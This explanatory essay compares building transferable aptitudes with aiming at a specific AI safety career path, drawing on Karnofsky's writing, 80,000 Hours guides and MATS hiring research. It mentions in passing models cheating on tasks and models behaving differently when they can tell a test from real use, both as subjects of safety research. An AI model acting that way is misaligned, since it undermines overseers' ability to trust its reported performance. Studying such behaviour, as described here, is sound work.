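# Building transferable aptitudes or aiming at a specific AI safety career path

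## What is being chosen: an aptitude, a role or a problem

AI safety is work to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research, policy, security, communication and running the organisations that do this work. People who want to enter the field get two kinds of career advice. Some advisers tell them to become very good at something widely useful, such as managing organisations or explaining ideas to the public, and to take that skill wherever it is most needed. Others tell them to pick a particular role or problem and then learn exactly what it requires. The choice matters because training can take years, and the field may look quite different by the time they finish.

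The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, some 600 of them in technical work, up from 400 in total three years earlier. The figure for each organisation is an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The overall estimate is probably too low. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table, and another inferred from a series of upward revisions that the true technical count might be 50% higher, or even double.

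### The work and the employers

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes technical research as a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on existing AI models. They devise and run tests for dangerous behaviour, then try out ways of preventing what they find. This takes a lot of programming, and many of these researchers have the job title of software engineer. Theoretical researchers reason, usually with mathematics, about systems that do not exist yet. They might try to prove that a certain kind of algorithm will have a desirable property. There are fewer jobs in theoretical research than in empirical research.

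Policy work covers a wide range of jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of hiring in the field, lists legal research, lobbying, compliance and drafting an AI company's internal rules under policy. Many of these jobs require people to be in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts are open only to citizens or people with a security clearance.

Information security means protecting computer systems and their data from intruders. For an AI company, that data includes the trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

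Communication work includes journalism, videos and podcasts. The Tarbell Fellowship trains writers in AI journalism and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* classes communication as fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people and creating the courses, events and funding they rely on.

Organisations also need operations staff to handle contracts, payroll, recruitment and office systems. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes the more senior jobs of this kind: the chief operating officer, who turns strategy into working systems; the chief of staff, who takes on some of the chief executive's work; the recruiting lead; and the programme manager, who designs and runs programmes such as fellowships and conferences. All these categories overlap. A research manager, for example, helps researchers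 plan and finish their projects, which takes some scientific knowledge and a lot of ordinary management.

AI companies, nonprofits, governments and universities all employ such people, though for different work. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses three years of advertisements from 540 organisations on the 80,000 Hours job board, which tags each job with one or more skills.

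| Type of employer | Advertisements | Most frequent skill tags |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Academia | 229 | research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

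These four groups account for fewer than half of the advertisements because Zurek left many organisations unclassified, especially small companies. The UK's AI Security Institute alone accounts for 215 of the 386 public-sector jobs. Organisations also fill many positions without advertising them. The table therefore shows fairly well how the types of employer differ, but it is a poor guide to how many jobs each type has.

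### Where the advice comes from

Much of the career advice arose among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and especially among the movement's longtermists. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) roughly defines longtermism as the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral tasks of the present. People can worry about AI without holding that view, since AI could harm people who are already alive.

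Some of the advisers' assumptions reflect their audience, people who want above all to be useful and have not necessarily settled on AI. 80,000 Hours lists work on pandemic prevention and nuclear weapons among its top career paths, alongside several kinds of AI work. Someone who might switch between these problems has an obvious reason to want skills that apply to more than one of them.

The organisations that survey AI safety employers often run the courses, job boards or advising services they go on to recommend, so they are not disinterested sources of evidence. Their recommendations may well be right, and they are close enough to the employers to know things that outsiders do not.

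### Aptitude, path, career capital and field context

In a 2021 essay on longtermist careers, Holden Karnofsky used "aptitude" to mean a cluster of skills that a person can build in many jobs and apply to many problems, rather than an inborn talent. For example, a restaurant manager learns to hire, plan shifts, control costs and settle quarrels in the kitchen. The argument is that she could move to a hotel, a clinic or a charity and already have most of the skills she needs, though this is disputed.

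A career path is a planned sequence of steps towards a particular role on a particular problem. In surgical training, for example, each stage qualifies the student for the next, and someone who leaves halfway for another profession may find that much of the training has little use there. AI safety has looser versions of this. The 80,000 Hours guide to technical research starts with programming, mathematics and deep learning, the family of methods behind current AI systems, then covers whether to take a doctorate and how to find a job. It also includes a rough test for research engineers from the Google DeepMind safety team, which is whether the applicant can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Someone who has chosen that path can work out fairly exactly what to practise from a test like this.

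80,000 Hours' *Career capital* defines career capital as the skills, connections, credentials and financial resources that can help someone have a bigger impact in future, and its *Our new series on building skills* adds character. A nurse with ten years on the wards has clinical skill, but she also has a licence, former colleagues who would vouch for her, a habit of staying calm, and perhaps enough savings to live on for six months while she looks for something new. An aptitude covers only the skills. Two people can be equally good at the same work but have very different prospects, because one of them knows the people who are hiring or can afford an unpaid month. Advice to "build skills" can therefore be sound but leave out other things a particular person needs to get a particular job.

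Field context is knowing AI safety's problems, proposed solutions and organisations well enough to judge what is useful. An accountant who moves from a shipping firm to a hospital can close the books in his first month, but he doesn't yet know enough about hospitals to tell whether the radiologists' request for a second scanner is sensible or which of two departments to believe about next year's costs.

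Experienced people run into the same difficulty when they apply to AI safety organisations. 80,000 Hours describes professionals with suitable backgrounds who get early, rather vague rejections, often because their applications showed too little understanding of what the organisation is trying to do. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* calls this lack of context the biggest barrier for capable people entering the field, although BlueDot presents its own introductory course as the remedy. The amount of context needed varies by job. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations can typically hire finance and legal staff from outside the AI safety community, but programme managers and recruiters usually need to know the field already.

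Employers look for both knowledge of the field and motivation to work in it, and tend not to distinguish them, but a person can have one without the other. A journalist who has covered AI companies for years, for example, may know the field well and have no wish to join an AI safety organisation. Context here means only the knowledge. Both kinds of planner need some of it. An aptitude-first planner may learn it when a suitable job appears, whereas a path-first planner needs enough at the start to choose the target well.

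### Skill or role, broad or deep

A person planning a career can start by choosing a problem, a role or an aptitude, and let the other choices follow. If she starts with a problem, such as the theft of AI models, she could still write security software at an AI company, draft standards for a government agency or study past thefts at a think tank. If she starts with a role, such as security engineer at an AI company, she also narrows the problem, and she can find out from job advertisements what to learn. Both are path-first planning, which means choosing the role or problem and working backwards to the skills. Aptitude-first planning means choosing what to become good at, such as defending computer networks, before choosing the role or problem to apply it to. Strict aptitude-first planning leaves open even whether she will work on AI.

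Whether to plan around an aptitude or a path is independent of whether to be a generalist or a specialist, though people often confuse the two questions. A generalist's value lies in having several moderately developed skills, and a specialist's in having a single deep one. The confusion is natural because "widely useful" sounds like "broad", which suggests that aptitude-first planners are generalists and path-first planners are specialists.

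A man who has spent ten years solely on the security of large computer networks, first at a bank and then at a cloud provider, is a deep specialist, but he may still be planning aptitude-first. He has not chosen between AI companies, regulators and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and he means to get better at his work until one of them clearly needs him. A colleague with identical skills might have aimed for one AI company's security team from the start. If that company stops hiring, she needs a new target, while his plan goes on much as before.

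A generalist can follow a specific career path without becoming a specialist, for example by aiming at one named operations job. 80,000 Hours' *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for a chief of staff on its own operations team, lists running an operations team, supporting a senior leader, and working in consulting or project management as possible backgrounds. It treats involvement with effective altruism or AI safety as a plus, but stresses judgement, particularly the ability to take a half-formed issue and move people towards a decision. Someone who wants that job can plan backwards from the advertisement. She might work as assistant to the head of a growing company, ask to run a hiring round, and take a course on AI safety in the evenings.

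The confusion comes from treating the number of skills a person has as the number of fields that can use them. 80,000 Hours says in a guide that fieldbuilders tend to work across many areas without going far into any of them. It credits them with social and entrepreneurial skills of lasting value, but warns that the work offers relatively weak career capital outside AI safety. A statistician who does one thing very well, by contrast, can find work in medicine, insurance or government.

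Keeping the questions apart also changes what one can conclude from the evidence. 80,000 Hours reports that in two surveys AI safety organisations named senior management and operations as the hardest positions to fill. This is at least as good a reason to aim now at becoming a chief operating officer as it is to build general skills first and decide later. The surveys suggest that people with a mixture of skills, and perhaps simply people with experience, are in demand, but they do not support one way of planning over the other.

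### What the two sides dispute

Most of the disagreement between aptitude-first and path-first advisers comes down to five questions of fact and judgement.

- Does skill transfer between domains? Aptitude-first advice depends on it. If the restaurant manager's ability turns out to be mostly knowledge of restaurants, she has built less than she thought.
- How much of a person's skill survives a change of job? Even within one domain, some of what people learn is about a single employer's systems and colleagues, and they leave it behind when they go.
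- What do AI safety employers hire for? They may want general ability, evidence of having done nearly the same work before, or field context. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which draws on answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, suggests that context is often quick to acquire for someone who already has a relevant skill, except in technical research.
- What is flexibility worth when nobody knows which interventions will matter? Being able to decide later has a value, but a person who keeps every option open may never get good enough at one of them to use it.
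- How do short timelines and automation change the answer? AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, such as automating AI research. If that is a few years off, a long apprenticeship may end too late to help, and AI systems may by then do part of the work for which the person trained.

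## The case for building aptitudes first

Holden Karnofsky argued for aptitude-first planning in June 2021, in the essay that gave the word "aptitude" its special sense. He had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and had spent years hiring people and funding their projects. He wrote for longtermists in general, especially those early in their careers. That August he defended the argument in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, and admitted he had little evidence for parts of it.

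### Why start with the skill

Karnofsky argued that few jobs in 2021 were directly about longtermist goals, because longtermism was still a young idea. Finding a suitable vacancy at the right time depended a good deal on luck, so people learned little from being rejected. A graduate who wanted to research AI policy and got no offers couldn't tell whether she was bad at research or whether nobody happened to be hiring, and she had no obvious next step. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he added that most people are wrong about where they will be in ten years. A plan aimed at a single endpoint is therefore likely to fail eventually, even if it starts well.

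An aptitude is much easier to try than a specific career path. The graduate can't make a think tank create a post for her, but nearly every organisation needs people who can manage a project, and someone who wants to learn to explain things to the public can start a blog. Karnofsky particularly recommended small, growing organisations, because new employees there often get to try several kinds of work and find out which suits them. He thought that early in a career, performing well mattered more than believing in the employer's mission, as long as the work was reasonably enjoyable and sustainable.

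She also finds out fairly soon how she is doing from whether her manager promotes her. Her manager and colleagues can judge her work without sharing her views about AI.

The last step in the argument is that she can take the skill with her. A good project manager at a technology company would still be a good one at an AI company, or in pandemic prevention if she changed her mind about AI. Karnofsky gave the example of his wife, Daniela Amodei, who learned to manage people at technology companies before she went into AI. He also found that habits from his own job at a company that predicted macroeconomic events were useful when he started GiveWell and had to answer large, badly defined questions about charities.

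His interviewer, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, doubted that aptitudes transfer so easily. He said that getting into AI or biosecurity often requires knowing the field's people and literature, which makes that knowledge a kind of aptitude in itself. Karnofsky agreed that this is true of some jobs, so even on his account some skills transfer better than others. An adviser on AI policy has to learn about AI eventually, though perhaps not in her first job, while a manager may need to know very little about it. Karnofsky also knew biologists and physicists who had become excellent AI scientists remarkably fast.

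He contrasted this with path-first planning by describing two project managers. One hopes to learn skills that will get her a project management job at an effective altruist organisation. The other plans only to get good at project management and find out whether it suits him. Twenty years later, the effective altruist organisations have all the project managers they need, but an AI company outside the movement has a job that nobody foresaw. Although the job isn't project management, it requires a good manager and comes with a say in important decisions.

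The story favors the second manager less than it seems to. After twenty years in similar jobs, both managers have much the same skills, and the first could apply for the new job too. Karnofsky's point was that the second had all along been asking the more useful question of whether he was good at this or should switch to something else. If he had turned out to be mediocre, he would have noticed sooner, whereas she might have stayed because the job was part of her plan. But if the new job had required something that ordinary management doesn't provide, such as a security clearance or close knowledge of AI safety, the planner who had aimed at it would have had the advantage.

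Karnofsky accepted that the distinction between building aptitudes and aiming at a path is fuzzy. Someone who wants to be an economics professor needs a doctorate in economics either way, and he admitted that his framework adds nothing in that case. People who use the framework blur the distinction further. *Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)*, a worksheet loosely based on his essay and written for students and early-career people at a Stanford conference on existential risk, has participants first name the most important problems and imagine which skills solved them. They consider what they are good at only later, after a fair amount of path-first planning.

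### How good matters more than which

Karnofsky was asked which aptitude does the most good, and he answered that differences within an aptitude are probably much larger than most of the differences between aptitudes. He expected an outstanding person in any of the lines of work he listed to have an enormous impact, and someone struggling to keep her job to have much less, even if the job sounded important.

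Suppose, for example, that an adequate AI safety researcher does 15 units of good a year, an adequate operations manager does 10, and good people in either job do three times as much as adequate ones. A good operations manager then does 30 units, twice as much as an adequate researcher, even though research is more valuable than operations at the same level of skill. Someone who would be good at operations but only adequate at research should therefore go into operations.

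The size of the differences isn't enough by itself, though. A person who would be good at both jobs would do 30 units in operations and 45 in research, so she should choose research. The fact that good managers achieve three times as much as adequate ones doesn't affect her choice, because she would be good at either job. Karnofsky's claim matters to the choice only when someone would be much better at one thing than at another and can find out which.

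He came close to this point in the interview. He said the question is whether the differences people can predict between causes or paths outweigh the differences in how good they will be at them. He thinks they usually don't, or that the two are similar in size. He discounted differences between causes because they are hard to predict, but he didn't apply the same discount to ability, which a 22-year-old may find just as hard to predict. He would presumably answer that she can test her ability, whereas a year in a job may teach her little about which cause matters most.

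He gave two further reasons for putting excellence first. He called the job market "really unfair", because employers strongly prefer an incredible candidate to a great one, and a great one to a good one. He also said that people who are very good at something get to know others who are very good at what they do. He added that AI companies want impressive people on their boards, and that many board members had become well known in other fields.

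When Wiblin asked whether he had empirical grounds for his view, Karnofsky said that he mostly looked at people who were doing great things and asked how they had got there. That method leaves out everyone who became excellent at something and never found a use for it. Wiblin's acquaintances were some evidence against building aptitudes first. Many of them had gone straight into the job they thought would do the most good and had done very well, although he couldn't think of one who hadn't also expected to be good at it.

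Karnofsky also restricted the claim to the aptitudes on his list, which he chose because they all seemed roughly comparable in importance. For most pairs of them, he said, he would rather have a good person at one than an okay person at the other. He didn't extend this to whatever a person does best, and he advised most would-be entertainers to do something else because so many people want those jobs that beginners can spend years fetching coffee in the hope of an audition.

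### "Minimize N"

Karnofsky's rule of thumb for choosing among aptitudes is to "Minimize N", where N is the number of people who are more in demand for an aptitude than you are. Less formally, the rule is to do what you'll succeed at.

Leila, a hypothetical biology graduate, programs a little, organised a large student society and wrote a popular science column for the university newspaper. She estimates how she would compare with other people after five years of practice. The table's last column gives the number of useful openings, which the rule does not include.

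| Aptitude | People more in demand than Leila (N) | Useful openings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software engineering | 2,000 | 600 |
| Running organisations | 400 | 500 |
| Explaining science to the public | 60 | 20 |

Under the rule, she should choose writing, because 60 is the smallest N. But if employers fill every post in strict order of demand, she would be 61st in line for 20 writing posts and get none, whereas she would be 401st in line for 500 operations manager posts and get one. The rule works only if the aptitudes have roughly similar numbers of openings, or if many of the people ahead of her would rather do something else. Karnofsky's warning about entertainers shows that he had supply and demand in mind, but his formula has no term for the number of jobs.

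N also depends on how finely Leila divides up the aptitudes. She could bring it down to zero by choosing one as narrow as explaining protein folding to Portuguese teenagers. The rule therefore needs a list of aptitudes that are all fairly broad and known to be useful, as Karnofsky intended.

The numbers in the middle column are guesses about how good Leila will be in five years, and she can improve them only by trying the work. Karnofsky's other rule of thumb, to take intuitions and feelings seriously, helps her decide what to try. He reasoned that an aptitude takes years of effort to build, and people work harder at what they enjoy. He also thought people who follow their curiosity learn faster and find out sooner when a job isn't what they had pictured, though he didn't think their instincts are usually right about where they should end up.

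### Signs of being on track

For most aptitudes Karnofsky suggested how people could tell whether they were making progress, and for several he said how long it should take.

| Aptitude | Signs of being on track | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Running and supporting organisations | Raises, promotions and good reviews; close colleagues who would give a glowing reference and are impressive themselves | Not stated |
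| Politics and bureaucracy | Fast advancement by the institution's own standards; a way of working that feels sustainable | About a year for a first reading |
| Research on longtermist questions, done independently | Regular writing; several new and valid points; agreement from people whose judgement she respects; contacts that may lead to funding or a job | One year full-time, or two to three years at one day a week |
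| Communication | Success by the ordinary standards of the profession, or a growing audience of her own | Two to three years |
| Founding an organisation | Reasonable finances, no clear disasters, talented recruits | The first couple of years |
| Community building | A group that meets regularly, with at least ten or so regulars and a handful of very promising people | One to three years |

These are his guesses, not results from tracking beginners. He called the figure for research a very rough impression, and it applies only to people who are an excellent fit for the work. Someone who falls short after a year probably isn't an excellent fit, but may still be a decent one.

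The two research figures don't represent the same number of hours, since one day a week for two to three years comes to between 0.4 and 0.6 of a full-time year. Karnofsky expected part-time researchers to get more out of each day because ideas keep developing in the background. He also counted from when a person first sets time aside, whether or not she manages to use it. Many people find it hard to keep working with no boss and no deadline, and he thought this would stop more of them than a lack of good ideas would.

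The signs vary in quality. Promotions come from people with money at stake, but they also come faster at a growing company. Approval from other longtermists is closer to what a researcher needs, but it may reflect the tastes of a small circle. Karnofsky made some allowance for this by counting researchers as on track if the main organisations ignored them but other people noticed their work and offered help. This is fair to dissidents, but it also makes it easy for researchers who are making no progress to believe they are dissidents.

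Karnofsky thought people could judge their fit for an aptitude more reliably than their progress along a path. When Wiblin asked why, he said he wasn't really sure, then reasoned that doing well in the first year of a twenty-year plan is weak evidence of how year 15 will go, whereas a project manager who keeps getting promoted will probably keep improving. That seems right, but a path-first planner in the same job gets the same promotions and can draw the same conclusion about her management. She can't learn from them whether the job she is aiming for will exist. The aptitude-first planner has no better information, but finds it more useful because he is asking only whether he is good at management, which is easier to answer.

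### People who never get a direct job

Karnofsky expected some people to build an aptitude and never find a job working directly on longtermist goals, but he didn't regard them as failures. They could talk about the ideas with friends and colleagues, provided they didn't become a nuisance. They could improve community events by attending and saying what was wrong with them, and they could be people others respected and might want to imitate. They could also give money, or invest it and give later if nothing looked good enough yet. He counted raising children as a contribution too, though he was careful not to tell anyone to have them.

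Karnofsky put particular weight on being ready to switch. A strange organisation may call a successful engineer and ask her to move cities and take a large pay cut, because her skill has turned out to matter. Most comfortable people would say no. To say yes, she needs savings, enough contact with the field to understand it when she arrives, and a state of mind that he thought she would have to cultivate deliberately.

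He guessed that someone with rare skills who is truly ready to move often has a higher expected impact than someone barely coping in a fashionable job. Whether he is right depends on the probability that a suitable opening appears and the skilled person takes it, which nobody has measured. Suppose the engineer would do ten times as much good as the struggling employee if she moved. Counting direct work alone, she has the higher expected impact only if that probability is above one in ten. It has to be higher still if the opening comes late in her career, because she would have fewer years left to work.

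### How far he would take it

Karnofsky wanted people to use his framework alongside others, including the path-based one. He told 80,000 Hours that someone with two exciting offers, one of them in AI, should take the AI job. His advice changed if the AI job was dull and would teach them little, while the other job would help them grow. In career calls he asked people which jobs they were considering, what they had done well and liked in the past, and what they would be doing all day. He said he also told candidates for jobs at Open Philanthropy to ignore its impact and go wherever they would learn the most, even if that was a technology company.

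Karnofsky also stops giving this advice once someone is very good at her work, is no longer improving much and expects to stay in that line of work. He then tells her to find a way to work on AI. In its notes to the episode, 80,000 Hours summarised his view as being that most of a person's impact comes decades into her career, which assumes that AI timelines are long.

He also warned against collecting aptitudes. Someone who is both a decent engineer and a decent manager can do some jobs better than a pure engineer or a pure manager, but he thought specialisation was too powerful to give up early. He preferred people to start with one aptitude and add another when they saw an opening for it.

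He was even more wary of advice, including his own. An adviser knows very little of what people know about themselves, which is nearly everything relevant to the choice, so he discouraged readers from making a radically different decision because of what they thought someone else would recommend. That is an odd position for an essay full of recommendations, but he said he hoped people would use it to inform their own judgement.

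### What depended on the job market of 2021

Four years later, Karnofsky thought the job market had changed completely. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he recalled that AI safety work used to mean theorising, building a community or warning people, with little way to tell whether any of it helped. Now someone could join a team, try to stop a model from cheating on its tasks, and see whether it cheated less. Organisations also needed lawyers, security staff and people to run the business. He called it "insane" for people concerned about AI not to have looked for a job in the field.

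Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by then, and his wife was its co-founder and president, which gave him a large financial stake in the company. That is a reason to be cautious about his enthusiasm for jobs at AI companies. But the field's rapid growth since 2022 supports the general picture. Jobs may not have become easier to get, though, since the number of applicants may have grown just as fast.

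If there are more openings, luck matters less and a rejected applicant can learn more by applying elsewhere. People also have less need to practise outside the field. A project manager who would have had to learn at a software company in 2021 may now be able to learn at an AI safety organisation and pick up field context as she works. She can still plan aptitude-first, but she will more often end up in the job a path-first planner would have chosen. Clearer results inside the field also give people less reason to seek feedback elsewhere. But long-range career forecasts are no easier than before, and they may be harder in a field that changes this quickly.

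"Minimize N" becomes weaker advice too, because rank matters most when there are few places. If the number of useful writing posts rises from 20 to 100, Leila gets one, although 60 people are still ahead of her. But a careful security engineer protects a model better than a careless one, however many people applied for her job, and Karnofsky hardly changed his mind about the value of doing the work well. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that AI was probably the most important thing to work on, but that someone who would be miserable working on it and happy in another cause should probably choose the other cause. Earlier that year, *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), 80,000 Hours' collection of career advice from its podcast, opened with his 2021 remarks about becoming excellent at something.

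His view of donating changed as funding needs changed. In 2021 he thought taking a well-paid job to donate looked much worse than it used to, because longtermists had plenty of money and too few people able to spend it well. By 2025 he thought the case for giving was getting stronger, partly because there was more work to fund and it was awkward for one or two large funders to pay for all of it.

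Whether skills carry over from one problem to another doesn't depend on the number of vacancies. Karnofsky's evidence that a manager trained at a software company can run a team of AI safety researchers, for example, consists mainly of people he knew who had done something similar.

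## How aptitudes have been classified

Whether a skill carries over depends partly on how broadly it is defined. If someone who ran a supermarket now runs a laboratory, her aptitude has carried over if we define it as management, but she has lost a good part of it if we define it as retail management. Karnofsky and several others have listed aptitudes for AI safety or for longtermist work in general. They divide much the same work differently, largely because they wanted the lists for different purposes.

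### Five lists

Karnofsky's 2021 list has nine aptitudes: organisation building, political and bureaucratic work, conceptual and empirical research, communication, entrepreneurship, community building, software engineering, information security and academia. In a reply to a comment, he said he had looked for aptitudes that people can test early, stick with if it goes well, and fairly reliably build a career around.

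Some entries are much broader than others. Organisation building covers twelve kinds of work, from executive leadership and recruiting to office management, accounting and corporate law. Research means reaching correct conclusions on questions that affect what effective altruists should do, such as when transformative AI will arrive or how to divide money between grantees. Technical AI safety research has no entry of its own. Karnofsky mentions it mainly under software engineering, and describes academic study of AI as a way into scientific jobs at AI companies.

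At the time, 80,000 Hours sorted careers into five categories. One of its staff, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, called these categories too high-level and thought Karnofsky's list might help improve them. 80,000 Hours published eight skill sets in February 2024. Five have close counterparts in Karnofsky's list: politics and policy, building organisations, research, communication, and software. The other three are engineering, knowledge of an emerging power such as China, and expertise relevant to a top problem. 80,000 Hours gave Karnofsky some of the credit, and said it wanted to reach readers who were neglecting career capital because they wanted to have an impact straight away.

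80,000 Hours' *The most useful skills for making a difference* lists eight categories of skills that the organisation's staff thought likely to help with global problems. The last category includes vaccinology, AI hardware and development economics, which have little in common except that someone working on a large problem might need them. 80,000 Hours advises readers to choose between the eight mainly by personal fit, because each is so broad that the differences in usefulness are probably minor. That may be true on average, but jobs within a category can differ considerably in usefulness. An engineer, for example, might design air filters for hospitals or gearboxes for sports cars.

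Sam Clarke's list covers only AI governance, which deals with the policies and institutions that shape how AI develops. Clarke had worked in the field for about three years, including about six months on how people enter it, and had spent about five hours asking employers what they needed. The list is a guide to which governance work might suit someone and which skills they still lack.

Clarke divides research into four aptitudes. Macrostrategy deals with large questions that nobody has yet defined properly. To judge whether banning big technology companies from buying AI start-ups would reduce risk, for example, a macrostrategist has to work out what the answer depends on, such as whether the ban would speed up AI development or weaken Western companies relative to Chinese ones, and then how much each factor matters. Policy development turns a goal into a concrete proposal, such as a licensing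 scheme for training powerful models. Well-scoped research answers a question that is already clear, and distillation means explaining existing ideas well. Clarke's other aptitudes are public communication, political and bureaucratic work, and management and mentorship. Clarke expects managers to be good at the work they manage, so the management aptitude is narrower than Karnofsky's, which includes managers with only general skills.

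MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, to learn whom to admit and how to train them. The resulting report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), describes three types of researcher. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments and use original, high-level ideas to choose what to test. Iterators are strong experimenters who run a test, learn from it and quickly move on to the next. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work as communicators, people managers and project managers.

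Suppose a team wants to know whether a model behaves better when it can tell a test from real use. A Connector might work out what would count as evidence and why the answer would matter more for a far more capable model. An Iterator might run twenty versions of the experiment within a week and drop the fifteen that showed nothing. An Amplifier might notice that two colleagues are running the same test, get them more computing time, and explain the result to a funder.

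These types aren't quite aptitudes in Karnofsky's sense. The main research phase at MATS lasts ten weeks, too short to train most people from scratch, so the programme relies heavily on finding applicants who are nearly ready. Its types therefore describe people as they arrive, including their temperament, although the report also explains how each type develops. Few people fit purely into one type, according to yams and colleagues, who left many influential researchers out of their examples because they couldn't place them. They also mention earlier classifications, including John Wentworth's division into theorists, experimentalists and "distillators", and Charlie Rogers-Smith and Rohin Shah's division into research leads and contributors.

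In its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours changed the principle and sorted skills by how widely people can use them. 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* starts with six that help in every job:

- using AI for real work
- taking care of oneself
- personal effectiveness
- prioritisation, forecasting and decision-making
- social skills
- learning how to learn

Most people don't make any of these the main focus of a career. For a main focus, the guide recommends four transferable skills: leadership and management, operations management, policy and politics, and communications. It also lists five specialist skills: machine learning research and engineering, AI governance and strategy, cyber and information security, expertise in an emerging power, and expertise in AI hardware. It gives economics, applied mathematics, synthetic biology and several other fields as further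 options.

The guide selects skills by how useful they are in high-impact jobs, how quickly people can learn them relative to their value, how well they transfer, and whether AI is likely to make them more valuable. It illustrates transfer by comparing management, which practically every organisation needs, with expertise in early Roman portraiture. 80,000 Hours thinks that nearly everyone could agree on the transferable skills, but that the choice of specialist skills depends on which problems a person considers most important.

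### The lists side by side

The rows below group similar work. A dash means that a list has no clear equivalent.

| Work | Karnofsky, 2021 | Eight skill sets, 2024 | Clarke, AI governance | MATS types, 2024 | Career guide, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running organisations | Organisation building; entrepreneurship | Organisation-building | Management and mentorship | Amplifier | Leadership and management; operations |
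| Government | Political and bureaucratic | Policy and political | Policy development; political and bureaucratic | – | Policy and political |
| Research | Conceptual and empirical research; academia | Research | Macrostrategy; well-scoped research | Connector; Iterator | Machine learning research; AI governance and strategy |
| Communication | Communicator; community building | Communicating ideas | Distillation; public communication | Part of Amplifier | Communications |
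| Software and security | Software engineering; information security | Software and tech | – | Part of Iterator | Machine learning engineering; information security |
| Other expertise | – | Emerging power; engineering; expertise on a top problem | Part of well-scoped research | – | Emerging power; AI hardware |
| Left out, or without an entry of its own | Negotiation; teaching; technical safety research | Negotiation; information security | Negotiation; grantmaking; field-building; leadership | Governance; security | Negotiation; research in general; ordinary software engineering |

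Clarke names grantmaking, field-building and leadership as gaps, and describes leadership as a combination of management and strategy. MATS left governance out of its analysis because it wasn't confident it had enough interviews with governance organisations.

A reader of Karnofsky's essay suggested negotiation as an aptitude in the comments. It involves knowing one's own interests, understanding other people's even when they can't state them, and inventing settlements that nobody had considered. The reader imagined an AI company in 2050 that thinks it could build a transformative system if it had ten to a hundred times its current computing power. Karnofsky's list covers good managers, researchers, engineers and security staff, as well as sympathetic officials, but nobody whose particular skill is negotiating with investors, the American government and the Chinese government, all of whom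 want different things.

Karnofsky liked the suggestion but thought negotiation was probably a secondary aptitude, which people often develop later as they rise in an organisation or in politics. That is a reasonable argument for leaving it off a list for beginners, but a poor one if the list is meant to cover what AI safety needs. Another commenter proposed education and training, for people who run courses and workshops.

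A third suggested that some success comes from spotting an unusual opportunity and dropping everything to pursue it, as early cryptocurrency traders did. Others in the discussion agreed that people can practise this to some extent. None of the five lists has a separate entry for it, though it resembles entrepreneurship and the readiness to switch jobs that Karnofsky recommended to everyone.

### Where an aptitude becomes a path

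Karnofsky said there wasn't much difference between an aptitude and a path in information security or academia. For academia, his reason was that the career is fairly self-contained. Each stage mostly prepares a person for the next, and a university won't accept project management experience in place of a doctorate.

An aptitude becomes a path when people learn it in much the same sequence of jobs in which they use it. A project manager can learn in a hospital and later work at an AI company, but a security engineer learns mostly by working in security. Choosing an aptitude leaves some decisions open for both a security engineer and an academic, but the engineer has already settled her occupation, and the academic has settled the sector she will work in.

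Political work is also close to this point, although Karnofsky didn't say so. He calls it an aptitude, but his advice works backwards from a role. He advises people to choose an institution first, then ask its senior staff how long it takes to reach the kind of position they want and what they will have to do on the way. Some other entries fall on both sides of the boundary. Organisation building includes corporate law, but people don't become lawyers by being flexible at a small, growing company.

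Karnofsky's nine aptitudes can be ranked roughly by portability, meaning how many employers and problems a person could take each one to without long retraining.

1. **Organisation building.** Nearly every organisation needs it, whatever it works on. Karnofsky thought people could often move between its branches too, though least easily in communications, accounting and law.
2. **Software engineering.** Just about any engineering job teaches it, and AI companies, political groups and possibly biosecurity organisations can use it. It ranks below organisation building because plenty of organisations employ no engineers.
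3. **Communication.** Clear writing is useful anywhere, but knowledge of an audience isn't. Karnofsky tells communicators to start by asking which kind of person they understand unusually well.
4. **Information security.** Banks, cloud providers and AI companies all need it, though they need it from people who remain security specialists.
5. **Entrepreneurship.** Founders learn to raise money, hire people and do many things just well enough. But Karnofsky warns that it can take more than ten years before a founder can responsibly leave, so she may have a portable skill and be unable to take it anywhere.
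6. **Conceptual and empirical research.** Habits of careful reasoning carry over better than knowledge of a subject. Karnofsky suggests starting with whatever topic a person has the energy to write about, and expects success to lead to work in the same general area.
7. **Community building.** An organiser can learn to run good meetings anywhere. Much of her value, though, lies in knowing a particular set of people, and she has to start again with a new one.
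8. **Political and bureaucratic work.** Advancement depends on how long a person stays and how well she meets one institution's written and unwritten expectations.
9. **Academia.** It requires an early choice of field and the credentials that go with it. Some fields have good exits, such as AI into companies and economics into policymaking, while others have few.

The top and bottom of this ranking are fairly secure, but the middle could easily be ordered differently, since it is based on descriptions of the work rather than records of people changing jobs.

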